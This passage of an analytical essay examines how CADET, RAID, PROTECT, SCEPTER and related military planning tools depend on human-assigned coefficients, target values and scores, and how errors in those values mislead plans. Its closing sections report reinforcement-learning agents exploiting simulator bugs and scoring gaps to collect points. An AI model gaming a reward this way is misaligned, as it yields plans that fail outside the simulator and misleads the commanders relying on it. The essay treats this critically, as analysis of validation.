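- attacker's personnel losses = K × attacker's posture factor × R^0.41
- defender's personnel losses = K × defender's posture factor × R^−0.41

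K sets the general level of losses, and weapon losses are a fixed multiple of personnel losses. The formula shows which wrong inputs matter most in a single engagement:

| Wrong input | Attacker's estimated losses | Defender's estimated losses |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's strength entered at half its true value | 25% too low | 33% too high |
| Terrain factor 10% too low | 4% too low | 4% too high |
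| Attacker's posture factor 10% too low | 10% too low | No change |
| K 10% too low | 10% too low | 10% too low |

The small exponent reduces the effect of errors in strength and terrain, which a staff can debate using a map and an intelligence report, but it does not reduce the effect of an error in K, which is hidden in the program.

Dupuy's version gave results that did not match what CADET's users expected. Ground and colleagues report that the developers assembled panels of active and retired officers and changed both the equations and the coefficients to fit the panels' judgement. Ground and colleagues justify the change by agreement with practitioners and report no comparison with losses in actual battles. The officers may well have been right, since they knew current weapons and tactics. But CADET's casualty figures would from then on look reasonable to experienced officers because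 the developers had fitted them to such officers' judgement.

Experts had predicted that ground commanders would use drones mainly to confirm what they already knew or suspected. Younger officers instead made them a primary source of intelligence, and the developers attributed the experts' view to older officers' experience with aircraft grounded by bad weather. Users of all kinds also tended to overlook the time a drone spends on refueling and maintenance between flights. CADET's timetable corrected this by showing how few aircraft were available to keep a target under constant watch. Anyone who doubted the timetable could check it by timing a drone on the ground, but nobody can check a casualty forecast that way before the battle.

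### Nine judges and a blind test

By 2002 the developers had compared CADET with human staffs. They took sketches of five brigade-sized attacks from Army exercises, along with the matrices the original staffs had drawn up by hand, and ran the sketches through CADET. A retired officer then edited the program's output, changing or deleting 2 to 3 percent of the entries.

Each plan appeared in two versions, one that looked handmade and one that looked machine-made, for a total of 20 packages. The developers added spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to make a CADET plan look handmade, and corrected them to make a human plan look machine-made. Nine judges, mostly serving Army and Marine officers and mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, each graded four random packages, no two from the same scenario. Nobody told them how the plans had been produced. They graded correctness, completeness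 and overall quality compared with current practice, where a 5 meant the typical standard.

CADET averaged 4.2 and the human staffs 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. CADET won two scenarios, lost two and drew one. Its plans took about 0.4 person-hours each, against 16 for a staff. The saving is clearly large, but the 16 hours is an estimate by people familiar with similar exercises, and the 0.4 leaves out the time needed to enter the sketch.

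The grades are weaker evidence. Nine judges graded four packages each, so each side's plans received about 18 grades, and the uncertainty on the difference is roughly plus or minus 1.3 points. CADET could have been a point and a half worse than the staffs or a point better. The grades for the human plans also varied with presentation. These plans averaged 3.9 in their original style, so the same plans retyped to look machine-made must have averaged about 4.9 for the overall human average to reach 4.4. The change in style alone went with a difference of about one point, five times the difference between the staffs and CADET, which shows how noisy the grades were.

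Even a larger panel would have caught only some errors in the stored rules. A judge can spot a plan that sends artillery out of range of its target, leaves a battalion without resupply or moves a brigade faster than its trucks can drive. The minefield rule in Kott and colleagues' paper contains an error of this sort. Its description calls for resupply whenever the unit needs more ammunition, but the algorithm printed with it orders a full resupply only if ammunition and fuel are both low, and a refueling if only fuel is low. A unit with a full tank and no mines gets nothing. If the working program had the same gap, a careful logistics officer might have noticed the missing delivery, but only in a scenario where a unit ran low on ammunition and not fuel, whereas verification would find the gap without a scenario.

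A wrong loss coefficient produces no such sign in the plan. One sample printout shows a unit finishing at 83 percent of its personnel. If the coefficient, K, were a quarter too low, the true figure would be about 77 percent. Both figures are plausible, so a judge would have no reason to object to either. The judges also came from the same profession as the panels that had adjusted the formula, so they were likely to share any mistaken belief the panels held. Their approval shows that the plan resembled what a competent staff would write, but not that its casualty forecast was accurate.

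### Eight officers at Fort Leavenworth

An Army laboratory at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, put CADET into a fuller set of planning tools and gave it to officers who had never used it. *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) reports that eight majors and lieutenant colonels trained for four hours and then split into two groups of four. (A later account by the developers gives two teams of eight.) One group planned an operation by hand and the other with the software. The next day they swapped methods and planned a similar operation. Each group had to produce three courses of action and a synchronization matrix for the one it liked best.

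The computer-assisted plans compared favorably with the manual ones, and Rasch and colleagues thought computer assistance could save several hours. They did not claim statistical validity, and no blind judges graded the results. In one comparison, both groups' plans led to similar estimates of time and losses. Any estimates that came from CADET used the same stored coefficients for both groups, so their similarity is little evidence that the coefficients were right.

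The officers edited only 10 to 15 percent of the program's entries, which Rasch and colleagues took as a sign that the officers agreed with the rest. But the same officers had trouble understanding the matrix, which was much larger and more detailed than the ones they were used to. The developers suspected that such a table works as shorthand for one's own thinking but explains someone else's poorly. People who struggle to read a plan will also leave most of it alone, so the low editing rate could reflect either agreement or a failure to check.

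Some planners had worried that a computerized process would make Blue's plans predictable. The trial produced no evidence of this, but it had no opponent trying to predict the plans.

### Foresight that was not there

The developers' most useful lesson was that CADET anticipated the enemy, Red, far less than it seemed to. Its plans impressed the judges, who never felt that the program paid too little attention to Red. The plans appeared to foresee and parry Red's actions several moves ahead. In *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, written while RAID was under way, Kott and Ownby (2015) call this "largely an illusion". CADET worked backward from the key events in the human's sketch and attached stored reactions to them. It could not look ahead, invent a strategy or consider that Red might be hiding something.

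So the experienced officers in the blind test missed a doubtful coefficient and also credited the finished plan with a kind of reasoning that had never taken place. If the sketch anticipated the wrong Red attack, CADET would still plan for that attack in great detail.

Kott and Ownby also note that the program ignored fear, bias and confusion on both sides, and the way errors and rumors spread through a chain of command. They considered these shortcomings typical of the best tools of the day. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started RAID in 2004 to address some of them.

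### How RAID predicted an enemy

RAID worked on a smaller scale than CADET, with about a company of Blue infantry fighting irregular forces in a city. It read the position, strength and movement of units from a data feed. The Blue commander supplied priorities and key objectives. He could also enter his own estimate of the enemy's intentions; otherwise, the program used its own assumptions (Kott and Ownby, 2005, *Tools for Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations*).

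Its stored knowledge included three-dimensional terrain down to doors and windows, weapon range and lethality, the probability of spotting or killing a target, vehicle speeds, and rules for how a side's goals affect its choice of tactics. The numbers for how much each side valued an outcome came at first from experts' rules of thumb, and the developers planned to refine those numbers through automated learning.

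The program then made three sets of calculations. A model of the enemy's state of mind used a network of probabilities to link observed behavior to emotions and goals, and labeled a Red team as, for example, "demoralized" or likely to defend in place. A separate module looked for feints by weighing what Red would lose by attempting a deception against what it would gain if the deception worked. The last part treated the fight as a game, though not a zero-sum one like the Tannenberg matrix. It built sequences of moves that could take Blue to its goal, then Red's countermoves, then Blue's answers, and grouped them into clusters so that it could search the clusters instead of every possible move.

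In the first trials, a prediction covered the next 30 minutes and took two minutes on average to produce. The commander saw it as an overlay or animation on a map, showing Red's expected moves, Blue's recommended moves and the places where the two sides would probably clash. He could use it, ask for another or ignore it.

### RAID against a staff of four

*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports two experiments in 2005 in which Blue commanders had to follow RAID's general recommendations, departing from them only as needed to carry them out. This rule made the experiments a cleaner test of the software, but it also meant they could not show whether a commander would catch bad advice.

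The same commander fought each battle twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with a staff of two operations and two intelligence experts. Blue had 18 four-man teams and five armored vehicles, and Red had 20 three-man teams. Five experienced wargamers played Red freely without knowing whether they faced the staff or the software, and afterwards said they could not tell. The battles took place in the Army's OneSAF Testbed, and both sides could see every unit on the map. The developers chose this artificial condition for the first year to keep the problem manageable.

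RAID scored higher in 11 of 18 pairs of games. A result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in four. Its average lead was 2.8 points in the first experiment, and in the second it scored 75.5 against 72.3. Ownby and Kott call the evidence statistically significant, but the reported confidence levels were 92.6 and 81 percent, both below the usual 95. In the April 2005 scores, two of the nine pairs supplied most of RAID's advantage, and in the other seven it led by an average of half a point.

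The score combined progress toward the objective, Red deaths, Blue losses, harm to civilians and other factors, using weights that the team tuned for each type of mission. Operational experts reviewed those weights, which is more scrutiny than Cantwell's 24 ranks received. A different weight on civilian casualties could still shrink or widen a three-point lead.

RAID did better at prediction than the overall scores suggest. On average, the human staff's errors in forecasting where Red teams would go were twice as large as RAID's. RAID also identified demoralized teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner than the staff did. In one game it labeled a team on Blue's flank "cowardly", the commander left the flank without reinforcements, and the team never attacked. But the organizers had told certain Red teams which emotions to act out, so RAID was detecting acted emotions, and a real fighter who hangs back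 may be frightened or just waiting. Deliberate deception was harder for both RAID and the staff to detect. Of nine feints, RAID caught four and the staff caught three.

A game against live opponents is a harder test of stored estimates than a judge's grade. If RAID overrated a Blue rifle compared with the simulation's tables, its advice would get simulated soldiers killed and the score would fall. An error that RAID and the simulation shared would not lower the score, and such errors were more likely because the developers had used the same simulation to study both sides' capabilities and tactics.

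Kott (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, describes later experiments, run in series of 20 to 30 games, in which Blue began with the locations of only about a fifth of the Red force. To measure accuracy, the team drew circles around the estimated positions and widened them until they covered half of the actual ones. The radius was 76 meters or less in 60 percent of RAID's estimates, and 115 meters or less in the same share of the staff's. This measure leaves out the worse half of each estimate, and the enemy in that half matters most to a platoon walking into an ambush. Kott acknowledges that the measure covers only the better half and that requiring the circles to cover 60 percent of the actual positions might have led to different conclusions.

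Kott also argues that a system should count as valid if its errors are no larger than those of human experts. This is sensible because some enemies hide better than others, so an absolute measure of error would depend on the enemy's skill as well as the program's. But a program can pass this test even if both it and the experts are badly wrong.

### What became of them

DARPA and two Army laboratories tried CADET in several larger projects. One combined it with FOX-GA, a program that generated courses of action, and another used it to plan intelligence collection. The developers describe demonstrations and experiments and present the tool as promising, but they do not report routine use by units in the field. Rasch and colleagues had expected that such tools could go into service soon.

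RAID got closer to Army use than CADET did. Kott reports that the Army was adopting the tool by the time the DARPA program ended in 2008. In exercises with real soldiers at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, a company commander used it from a command vehicle while a battalion staff ran it at a workstation. As of 2007, there were also plans to try it in an experimental version of the Army's main intelligence system. *Real time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision making (RAID)*, a draft encyclopedia article and so a weak source, counts 18 government-funded projects that had used RAID's game-solving technology by 2021.

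This work did not make such tools standard equipment. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026), a November paper from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, states that current command systems still lack built-in simulation for exploring courses of action during live operations.

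## PROTECT: target values in US Coast Guard patrol planning

In April 2011, Coast Guard boats in Boston Harbor began following patrol schedules computed by a game solver. Shieh, An and colleagues (2012) describe the system, PROTECT (Port Resilience Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism). It built on earlier software from the University of Southern California that randomized police checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport.

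PROTECT schedules patrols rather than planning campaigns. It sets when a boat leaves, which parts of the harbor it visits and what the crew does in each. The enemy chooses only which target to attack. Because the problem is so narrow, the solver can find the best schedule to within a known margin of error. Most potential errors in a schedule therefore come from the numbers people supply.

### Moving first

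PROTECT treats port security as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before responding. The Coast Guard is the leader because it patrols in plain view week after week. A terrorist, the follower, can learn by watching how often boats visit a terminal, but if the Coast Guard randomizes its schedule (a mixed strategy), he can't tell where they will be on a particular day.

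*A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) uses a small game to show that going first can be an advantage. The leader's payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a** | 3, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **Leader plays b** | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader does better by playing a, whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays c, so the leader gets 3. A leader who visibly commits to b gets 4, because the follower then prefers d. If the leader instead commits to a coin toss between a and b, the follower still prefers d, and the leader averages 4.5.

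In a zero-sum game, the leader gains nothing by going first, and the best commitment against a rational follower is the maximin mix. The Boston game was zero-sum, which partly answers the "legitimate concerns" that *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) mentions about whether the leader-follower model always fits. The model assumes that the attacker has observed the defender's strategy, but the maximin mix gives the same guarantee even if he has not.

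### What people supplied for Boston

Risk analysts from a contracted company studied the port's targets and gave each one a value, taking into account economic damage, injuries and deaths. Shieh and colleagues give no formula for weighing a death against money. The Coast Guard and the analysts also supplied the number of boats, the time limits, the geography, and what a crew could do in each place.

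An activity's effectiveness is the probability that it stops an attack. Suppose that stopping an attack on a target is worth 150 to the Coast Guard and failing to stop it is worth −50. If the activity works half the time, the expected payoff is 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 50 = 50. If it actually works 30 percent of the time, the expected payoff is 10. The planners set these probabilities according to how long an activity takes, reasoning that crews who stay longer are more likely to catch an attacker. That is plausible, but Shieh and colleagues report no trial that measured whether they are.

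Shieh, An and colleagues (2012) explain in *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* that the payoff depends only on which target the attacker chooses and how well the patrol covers it. This greatly simplifies the computation.

PROTECT assumes a zero-sum game, so the attacker's values are the Coast Guard's own with the signs reversed, and nobody had to estimate them separately. Designers of earlier systems of this kind had not assumed this. They allowed, for example, that a terrorist group might welcome the publicity from a failed attack. An and colleagues chose the zero-sum version as a simple first step, and report that the Coast Guard proposed to relax the assumption later. Under this assumption, an error in the Coast Guard's values is repeated in the attacker's. If the analysts underrate a fuel terminal, the model both understates the damage from losing it and predicts that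 terrorists will find it less attractive.

### From targets to patrols

The developers first let a patrol travel from any target to almost any other. This design required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets, did not account for a crew's ability to watch several targets at once, and struck the Coast Guard as micromanagement. The developers then grouped nearby targets into nine patrol areas. A patrol became a route through neighboring areas that starts and ends at the base within a time limit, with one activity in each area. Defense Media Network's *The Port Resiliency for Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism Model* lists the activities as query, observe and transit.

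Even nine areas allow very many routes, so the program merges those that visit the same areas with the same activities in a different order. It also drops any route that another dominates. For patrols of up to 90 minutes, this cut memory use from 540 megabytes to 20 and running time from 30 seconds to 11.

The solver then assigns a probability to each remaining combination. The program turns the combinations back into full routes, draws routes at random according to those probabilities, and picks a random start time for each. In one sample schedule, the boat leaves at 3 p.m. on the first day, goes through areas 5, 6 and 8 to area 9, and returns the same way.

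### A port with two targets

A much smaller port shows what a wrong target value does. One patrol can cover one of two targets, which the analysts value at 10 and 5. A patrol always stops an attack on the target it covers, and an attack on the other one always succeeds. If the patrol covers the first target with probability p, the expected loss is

- 10(1 − p) if the attacker chooses the first target
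- 5p if he chooses the second

The two are equal at p = 2/3, so the solver covers the first target two-thirds of the time, and the expected loss is 3.33 whichever target is attacked.

If the second target is really worth 10 and the attacker knows it, he will attack there. That target is uncovered two-thirds of the time, so the expected loss is 6.67, twice the forecast. With the correct values, the solver would have split the patrols evenly, for an expected loss of 5. The wrong value adds 1.67 to the expected loss and makes the port look much safer than it is.

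Overrating a target is less dangerous than underrating one, because only underrating can break the guarantee. If the second target is really worth only 2.5, the attacker chooses the first and the loss is 3.33, as the solver predicted. The Coast Guard could have reduced the loss to 2 by moving patrols to the first target, so the error wastes boat time.

### An attacker who makes mistakes

The airport system and its successors had assumed a perfectly rational attacker who always picks the target with the highest expected gain. Coast Guard headquarters and a team of mock attackers persuaded the developers to drop that assumption. PROTECT uses a quantal response model instead, in which the attacker usually prefers better targets but sometimes picks a worse one, and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The probability that he attacks target i is

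q_i = e^(λG_i) / (sum of e^(λG_j) over all targets j)

G_i is the attacker's expected gain from attacking target i, given how often patrols cover it, and λ measures how rational he is. At λ = 0 he chooses at random, and as λ grows he approaches perfect rationality. If two targets differ by 2 points in expected gain, he picks the worse one 27 percent of the time at λ = 0.5, about 5 percent at 1.5, and about once in 3,000 attacks at 4.

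This makes λ another assigned value. Coast Guard experts on terrorist behavior ruled out both extremes and suggested allowing for a broad range. The developers chose a range of 0.5 to 4 because, with the Boston payoffs, an attacker behaves almost randomly at 0.5 and almost fully rationally at 4. They then compared plans built for different values of λ and chose 1.5, which gave the best average result across the range. Shieh and colleagues call the choice of λ a complex issue that needs more work.

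The formula multiplies λ by the payoffs, so the meaning of λ depends on the scale the analysts used. Doubling every target value has the same effect as doubling λ. A maximin plan would not change, but the quantal response plan would be designed for a more rational attacker, even though the analysts' view of terrorists had not changed.

In the two-target port, planning for an attacker with λ = 1.5 raises the best share of coverage for the first target only from 66.7 to 68.2 percent. The extra coverage goes to the more valuable target because the attacker doesn't fully exploit the gap this leaves at the other one. If the second target is actually worth 10, this plan loses 6.80 to that attacker, compared with 6.64 for the maximin plan. Allowing for the attacker's mistakes therefore doesn't protect against errors in the values analysts assign to targets.

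There is good evidence that people choose imperfectly. In an online game that An and colleagues describe, participants picked one of eight targets, three of which had guards, and could win or lose 10 cents a point. The researchers used seven sets of payoffs, with responses from 40 attackers for each. The quantal response plan beat the full-rationality plan in all seven, with a statistically significant difference in five. But the participants could see every payoff and the exact probability of meeting a guard, and the defender's values were correct because the game defined them. The game therefore tested the model of how attackers choose, with paid volunteers in place of terrorists, but did not test whether planners can value targets correctly.

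### Tests with altered payoffs

Shieh and colleagues also ran simulations with the Boston data to test how robust the schedules were to errors. In one simulation, each target's coverage differed from the plan by up to 10 or 20 percentage points, as it might if a crew had to leave a patrol for another job. The quantal response plan did better than the full-rationality plan at every level of attacker rationality they tried. It usually has only one weakest target, while the full-rationality plan leaves several tied as the weakest, so a lapse at any of them gives the attacker a better opportunity.

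In another simulation, the researchers added random errors to the attacker's payoff values, with a standard deviation of 1 or 1.5 points on a scale from −5 to 10, and averaged the results of 200 samples. The Coast Guard's expected results improved under both plans.

The test changed only what the attacker wanted and left the Coast Guard's own losses as they were, so it is not strong evidence that wrong values do little harm. As Shieh and colleagues explain, a maximin plan is already designed for an attacker who wants to do the most damage, so an attacker with other preferences can only do the same damage or less.

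In the two-target port, if the attacker believes that the second target is worth 10 when its true value is 5, he attacks it and the expected loss is still 3.33. If the Coast Guard has the wrong value instead, the expected loss is 6.67. The published test covers the attacker's errors, but the errors that a contracted analyst is most likely to make, such as underestimating the damage from a fire at a terminal, are in the Coast Guard's values and can increase the loss.

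### Planning for a range of values

An analyst who isn't sure whether the second target is worth 5 or 10 can give the solver the whole range. The simplest approach applies maximin to the uncertain values as well as to the attacker's choice. In a zero-sum game like this one, that means setting every target to its highest plausible value. A less pessimistic approach minimizes regret, which is how much more a plan loses than the best plan for the true value would have lost. The table compares the two approaches for an attacker who knows the true value.

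| Plan | Time on first target | Loss if second target is worth 5 | Loss if it is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the estimate of 5 | 67% | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Minimize the largest regret | 58% | 4.17 | 5.83 |
| Guard against the worst value | 50% | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The most cautious plan protects against the higher value, but if the original estimate was right, it loses 5 where the first plan would have lost 3.33. That extra loss of 1.67 equals what the cautious plan saves if the true value is 10, so whether the trade is a good one depends on how likely the higher value is.

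A third method uses those likelihoods directly. If every value between 5 and 10 is equally likely, putting the patrol on the first target 58 percent of the time gives the lowest average loss, 4.64. Planning for either end of the range gives an average loss of 5. But planning for the midpoint, 7.5, also gives 4.64 to two decimal places, so in this port a sensible central estimate provides almost all of the benefit of the new method.

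Larger problems also take more computation. An and colleagues cite work by Christopher Kiekintveld, Janusz Marecki and Milind Tambe on games where the payoffs follow a probability distribution. Each possible set of payoffs is treated as a separate type of attacker with its own best reply. A continuous range of payoffs produces infinitely many types, so the solver has to approximate.

People also have to set the ranges. If the analysts estimate a target's value at 5 to 10 and the true value is 12, the cautious plan loses 6, more than the guaranteed maximum of 5. Planning for the worst value also sends boats toward the targets the analysts understand least, because vague estimates have high upper limits. A staff using this method would have good reason to study its most uncertain targets before scheduling patrols.

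### Boston before and after

Before PROTECT, the Boston patrols followed a weekly pattern, peaking on one day and dropping to very few on another. Crews visited some high-value areas often on some days and seldom on others, though the targets there were worth the same all week. Shieh and colleagues plotted the visits over several weeks and found that under PROTECT the low day had disappeared and the more valuable areas got more visits throughout the week. The comparison is rough because they obscured the actual counts for security and the Coast Guard had redrawn the patrol areas in the meantime. Still, it is convincing evidence that the schedules became less predictable. It also shows that the patrols followed the target values, whether or not those values were right.

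Defense Media Network reports that the new schedule exceeded the Coast Guard's required number of visits without extra boat hours or crews. Another measure of success was more frequent visits to the infrastructure that ranked highest in the service's Maritime Security Risk Analysis Model (MSRAM). According to USCG Proceedings, the Coast Guard has formally accredited the model, which covers more than 30,000 potential targets. But the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found in November 2011 that MSRAM relied on inherently subjective judgements by Coast Guard analysts, and that the service had not documented how the model's key assumptions and other uncertainties affected the results. If PROTECT's target values reflected the same judgements, extra visits to a target that analysts had mistakenly ranked too high would have counted as a success.

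The Coast Guard also set up an Adversarial Perspective Team, a red team that studied the port as people with ties to al-Qaeda might see it. The team assessed the patrols before and after the change and judged that they had become a better deterrent. This check is the most likely to find an underrated target, because the team's members asked what an attacker would want and didn't have to start from the analysts' list. But Shieh and colleagues publish no scores, and the team was partly assessing its own work, since it had helped persuade the developers to change the attacker model and had given the boat crews better guidance on how to patrol.

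The same overlap affects the other evidence. Crews filed documented reports of illicit activity only after PROTECT was introduced. Companies in the port said that "the Coast Guard seems to be everywhere, all the time". Shieh and colleagues credit both the schedule and the team's guidance, and the evaluation does not separate their effects. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), a later review of this research, describes a different system, TRUSTS, as the only one "truly evaluated in the field", with controlled experiments on fare evasion, crime and counter-terrorism patrols.

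Users could review each schedule, then accept it or add constraints and rerun the program. One user noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days and suspected a fault, but there was none. When 60 start times are drawn at random from the 24 hours of the day, about two hours will typically go unused.

Another user noticed that boats kept returning to the same area. The developers found that its assigned value was about ten times that of the areas boats rarely visited, so the solver was working correctly. The next question was whether the area deserved a value that high. An overrated target is much easier to notice than an underrated one, because frequent visits to an area stand out in a random schedule more than a shortage of visits does.

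The project gave people some chances to question the values. Researchers at Purdue University built a visual display of patrol patterns that, according to Defense Media Network, let Coast Guard personnel consider how their assigned risk values affected the schedule. Building the model also made the service reconsider why crews carried out certain activities and whether those activities were enough, which led to new patrol tactics.

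### Where PROTECT is used now

The Boston system started as a two-month trial on April 4, 2011, according to *From airports to ocean* (2011). Work on New York, a much more complicated port, followed in February 2012. By April 2013, the U.S. Coast Guard (2013) had completed pilots in both ports and was working to introduce the system nationwide. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes it as deployed in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports.

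PROTECT guided real patrols for some years in the 2010s, but it is unclear whether any port still relies on it in 2026. A U.S. Coast Guard web page says that the Boston station "continues using PROTECT", but this wording comes from the U.S. Coast Guard's *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012), a notice from that August, so it is not evidence of current use.

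## SCEPTER, Strategy Robot and COA-Bench: values inside the simulation and the score

For PROTECT, analysts could list a value for each target in a harbor, but nobody can write out a payoff for every pair of plans in a campaign with thousands of ships, aircraft and ground units. Several newer systems therefore play out plans in a simulator and compute a score from the results. People still decide how far a missile flies in the simulator, which details to leave out of a faster version of the simulator, what each side may do, and how to turn the results into a score.

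### A desert battle fought 212,000 times

*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) describes two attempts by US Army researchers to train an artificial commander. Both used TigerClaw, a scenario in which a Blue brigade must cross a dry riverbed (wadi), defeat Red and take ground. Both trained the commander by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives points for the results and gradually shifts toward the actions that score higher.

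The first version ran in StarCraft II, a commercial science-fiction strategy game. The researchers redrew the map and turned the game's siege tanks into armor and its marines into infantry. They took weapon ranges from open sources and speeds from the scenario's operations order. But they estimated how much damage each unit could inflict and absorb, aiming for a fight that would challenge both sides. The plan the program learned depended on those estimates, and real opponents are often badly matched.

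The program earned 10 points for crossing the wadi or destroying a Red unit, and lost 10 for retreating across it or losing a Blue unit. Trading one Blue unit for one Red unit therefore scores zero, and a crossing offsets the loss of any one unit, whether infantry or aviation. The trained program scored slightly higher than a human player and lost fewer units, though the human played only ten battles.

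The second version ran in OpSim, a military planning simulator that can also rank Blue's plans by casualties, ammunition, fuel and other criteria. A destroyed unit counted for 1 point and a damaged one for half a point, and Blue lost 0.01 points at every time step for each kilometer between a unit and its goal. A unit 10 kilometers from its goal therefore lost Blue 0.1 points a step, so ten steps of waiting there lowered the score as much as losing the unit. A commander might accept that trade-off between delay and losses, but few would recognize it from these point values.

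After 212,000 simulated battles, the learned commander lost 0.4 units on average, compared with about 4 for a commander built from experts' doctrinal rules. Red's losses rose from 5.4 to 8.4. The learned commander did this by fighting with its most lethal units, which had Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, and keeping vulnerable ones out of contact. An officer might do the same in open desert. But the score gave no points for clearing or holding ground, which is much of what infantry is for, so the program gained little by risking infantry. The casualty figures therefore can't show whether it found good tactics or exploited a gap in the scoring.

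Training also took a lot of computing. The StarCraft version ran 12,800 battles a day on 35 processors, and the researchers still found that pace too slow.

### How SCEPTER gets its speed

DARPA's *SCEPTER* program, the Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency, aims to run searches 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than real time, with up to 10,000 simulated agents. At those speeds, a three-week campaign would take between 18 seconds and three minutes. The search uses simplified versions of models that were developed with expert input and that the military already trusts. A few of the best plans then go to detailed simulators and human reviewers. The goal is to generate strategies that can compete with those of human planners in trusted simulators, so what the simulators model also determines what counts as success.

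Each way of simplifying a model relies on an assumption about how war works. One method that DARPA lists limits interactions to units that are near each other, which makes it hard to represent a missile fired from a thousand kilometers away. Another replaces curved relationships with straight lines. If ten interceptors stop eight missiles, a straight-line model predicts that twenty will stop sixteen, even if the attacker fires only twelve.

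Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI* describes the different approaches of three contractors DARPA hired. The program manager, Aaron Kofford, compared the goal to a chess engine that helps a player analyze games. Unlike a chess player, who has a short list of legal moves, a commander has unlimited options, so experts first have to narrow them to a set that the machine can search.

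At Parallax Advanced Research, experts draw that set as a flowchart in which each situation leads to a few plausible responses. A retired Air Force master sergeant drew one with almost a thousand events. People assign positive and negative values to the situations, and the software runs through the chart repeatedly to find the best paths. These values serve the same purpose as Cantwell's 24 ranks at Tannenberg, but there can be hundreds of them, and few people will read the whole diagram.

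BAE Systems runs existing military simulators and uses the data to build a faster imitation of them, which should keep the essential details and drop the minor ones. Marco Pravia, a BAE scientist, acknowledged to Breaking Defense that deciding which details are essential is a judgement call for human experts. A logistics officer and a fighter pilot, for example, could easily disagree about whether fuel deliveries are a minor detail.

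### Games that analysts draw

The third contractor, Charles River Analytics, had earlier built a tool for crises short of war, used by analysts with little experience of computer modeling. *Approaches to Extending Game-Theoretic Analyses to Complex, Real-World Scenarios* (Neal Reilly and Eusebi, 2022) describes how the analyst draws a graph of the actors, the actions open to each, their motivations, and how much each action helps or hurts each motivation. Links between actions record constraints, such as one action blocking another.

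The solver lists every combination of actions taken or not taken and deletes those that break a constraint. It then takes each actor in turn, holds everyone else's actions fixed, and removes the outcomes that actor would never pick. An actor rejects an outcome only if another is at least as good for all its motivations and better for at least one. The analyst therefore doesn't have to state how a government weighs prestige against trade, which is one of the hardest values to assign to a foreign leader. Without those weights, however, more outcomes remain. For a model of the South China Sea dispute with China, the United States and the Philippines, 23 actions and 18 motivations, the solver found about 50 plausible outcomes in a few seconds on a laptop.

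To keep the work manageable, the tool adds up the effects of actions and ignores their order. The South China Sea model then needs at most 23 × 18 = 414 values, and fewer in practice, because most actions affect only a few motivations. Neal Reilly and Eusebi give the example of buying several items, where the total cost is the same in any order. Military actions often don't work this way. Destroying an air-defense radar, for example, is worth much more before the bombers arrive than after. The analyst can add a constraint or a special case to handle this, but has to notice the problem first.

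The tool also ignores mixed strategies. This is reasonable for crises, because a crisis happens once and a leader would struggle to defend a decision made by rolling dice. However, the tool would find no solution for the Tannenberg matrix, where every pair of plans gives one side a reason to switch.

Policy experts tested the tool on the cyberattacks that hit Estonia in 2007, after its government moved a Soviet war memorial. The solver found one plausible outcome, in which Russia uses cyberattacks and proxies and NATO sets up a cyber center in Estonia. This is roughly what happened, but the match is weak evidence because the experts already knew the history when they chose each side's two to four options.

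The experts' model was missing two constraints that should have made certain actions mutually exclusive. A solver cannot distinguish a forgotten constraint from a choice the analyst meant to leave open, so someone who knew what the experts intended had to read the graph to find the omission.

For SCEPTER, Charles River Analytics is developing MERLINS-STAFF, a system that combines machine learning with written knowledge about the problem. After a first contract worth $4 million, DARPA awarded the company $9.9 million for a second phase (*Charles River Analytics to develop machine-generated battle planning*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, April 2024). The company uses real-time strategy computer games as its testbed, and says that in the first phase it cut training time by a factor of 1,000, played games lasting more than a day, and produced plans that people could understand. Those are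 useful advances in computation, but testing in a strategy game doesn't show whether the simulated forces resemble real ones.

### Why a search finds the simulator's mistakes

Suppose one plan in 10,000 exploits a bug in the simulator, such as a bridge wrongly made indestructible, and gets the highest score as a result. A staff that draws up three plans has a 0.03 percent chance of including such a plan. A search through 100,000 plans will almost certainly find one and recommend it, because the search cannot distinguish a high score earned by good tactics from one produced by a bug.

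Small random errors have a similar effect. If all the plans are equally good and the simulator's error on each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best-looking of three plans is overrated by 0.85 points on average, and the best-looking of 100,000 by about 4.4. If the plans' true quality instead varies as much as the errors do, about half of the winner's lead over the average plan is real. A bigger search is still worth running in that case because it finds a better plan, but its forecast of how well that plan will do is less trustworthy.

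*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes this as a known failure in reinforcement learning, in which a program finds the "tiniest inaccuracies" in a simulator and produces plans that fail outside it. The TigerClaw researchers' paper, *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, similarly reports that learning agents sometimes exploit loopholes in a simulator and learn unrealistic behavior to collect more points. For example, in a scenario about getting a brigade over a wadi, a loophole that let armor cross anywhere would remove most of the planning problem.

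*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes a score that rewards the wrong thing, which people have to change, from a simulated world that has a bug or lacks a rule, which they have to fix. It concedes that the two cases overlap. If tanks could drive over a cliff, the fault would be in the simulated world, and a programmer could correct it without asking anyone what the mission is for. If the artificial commander was wrong to hold its infantry back, the fault is probably in the score, and a human commander has to say what infantry should be doing before anyone can correct it.

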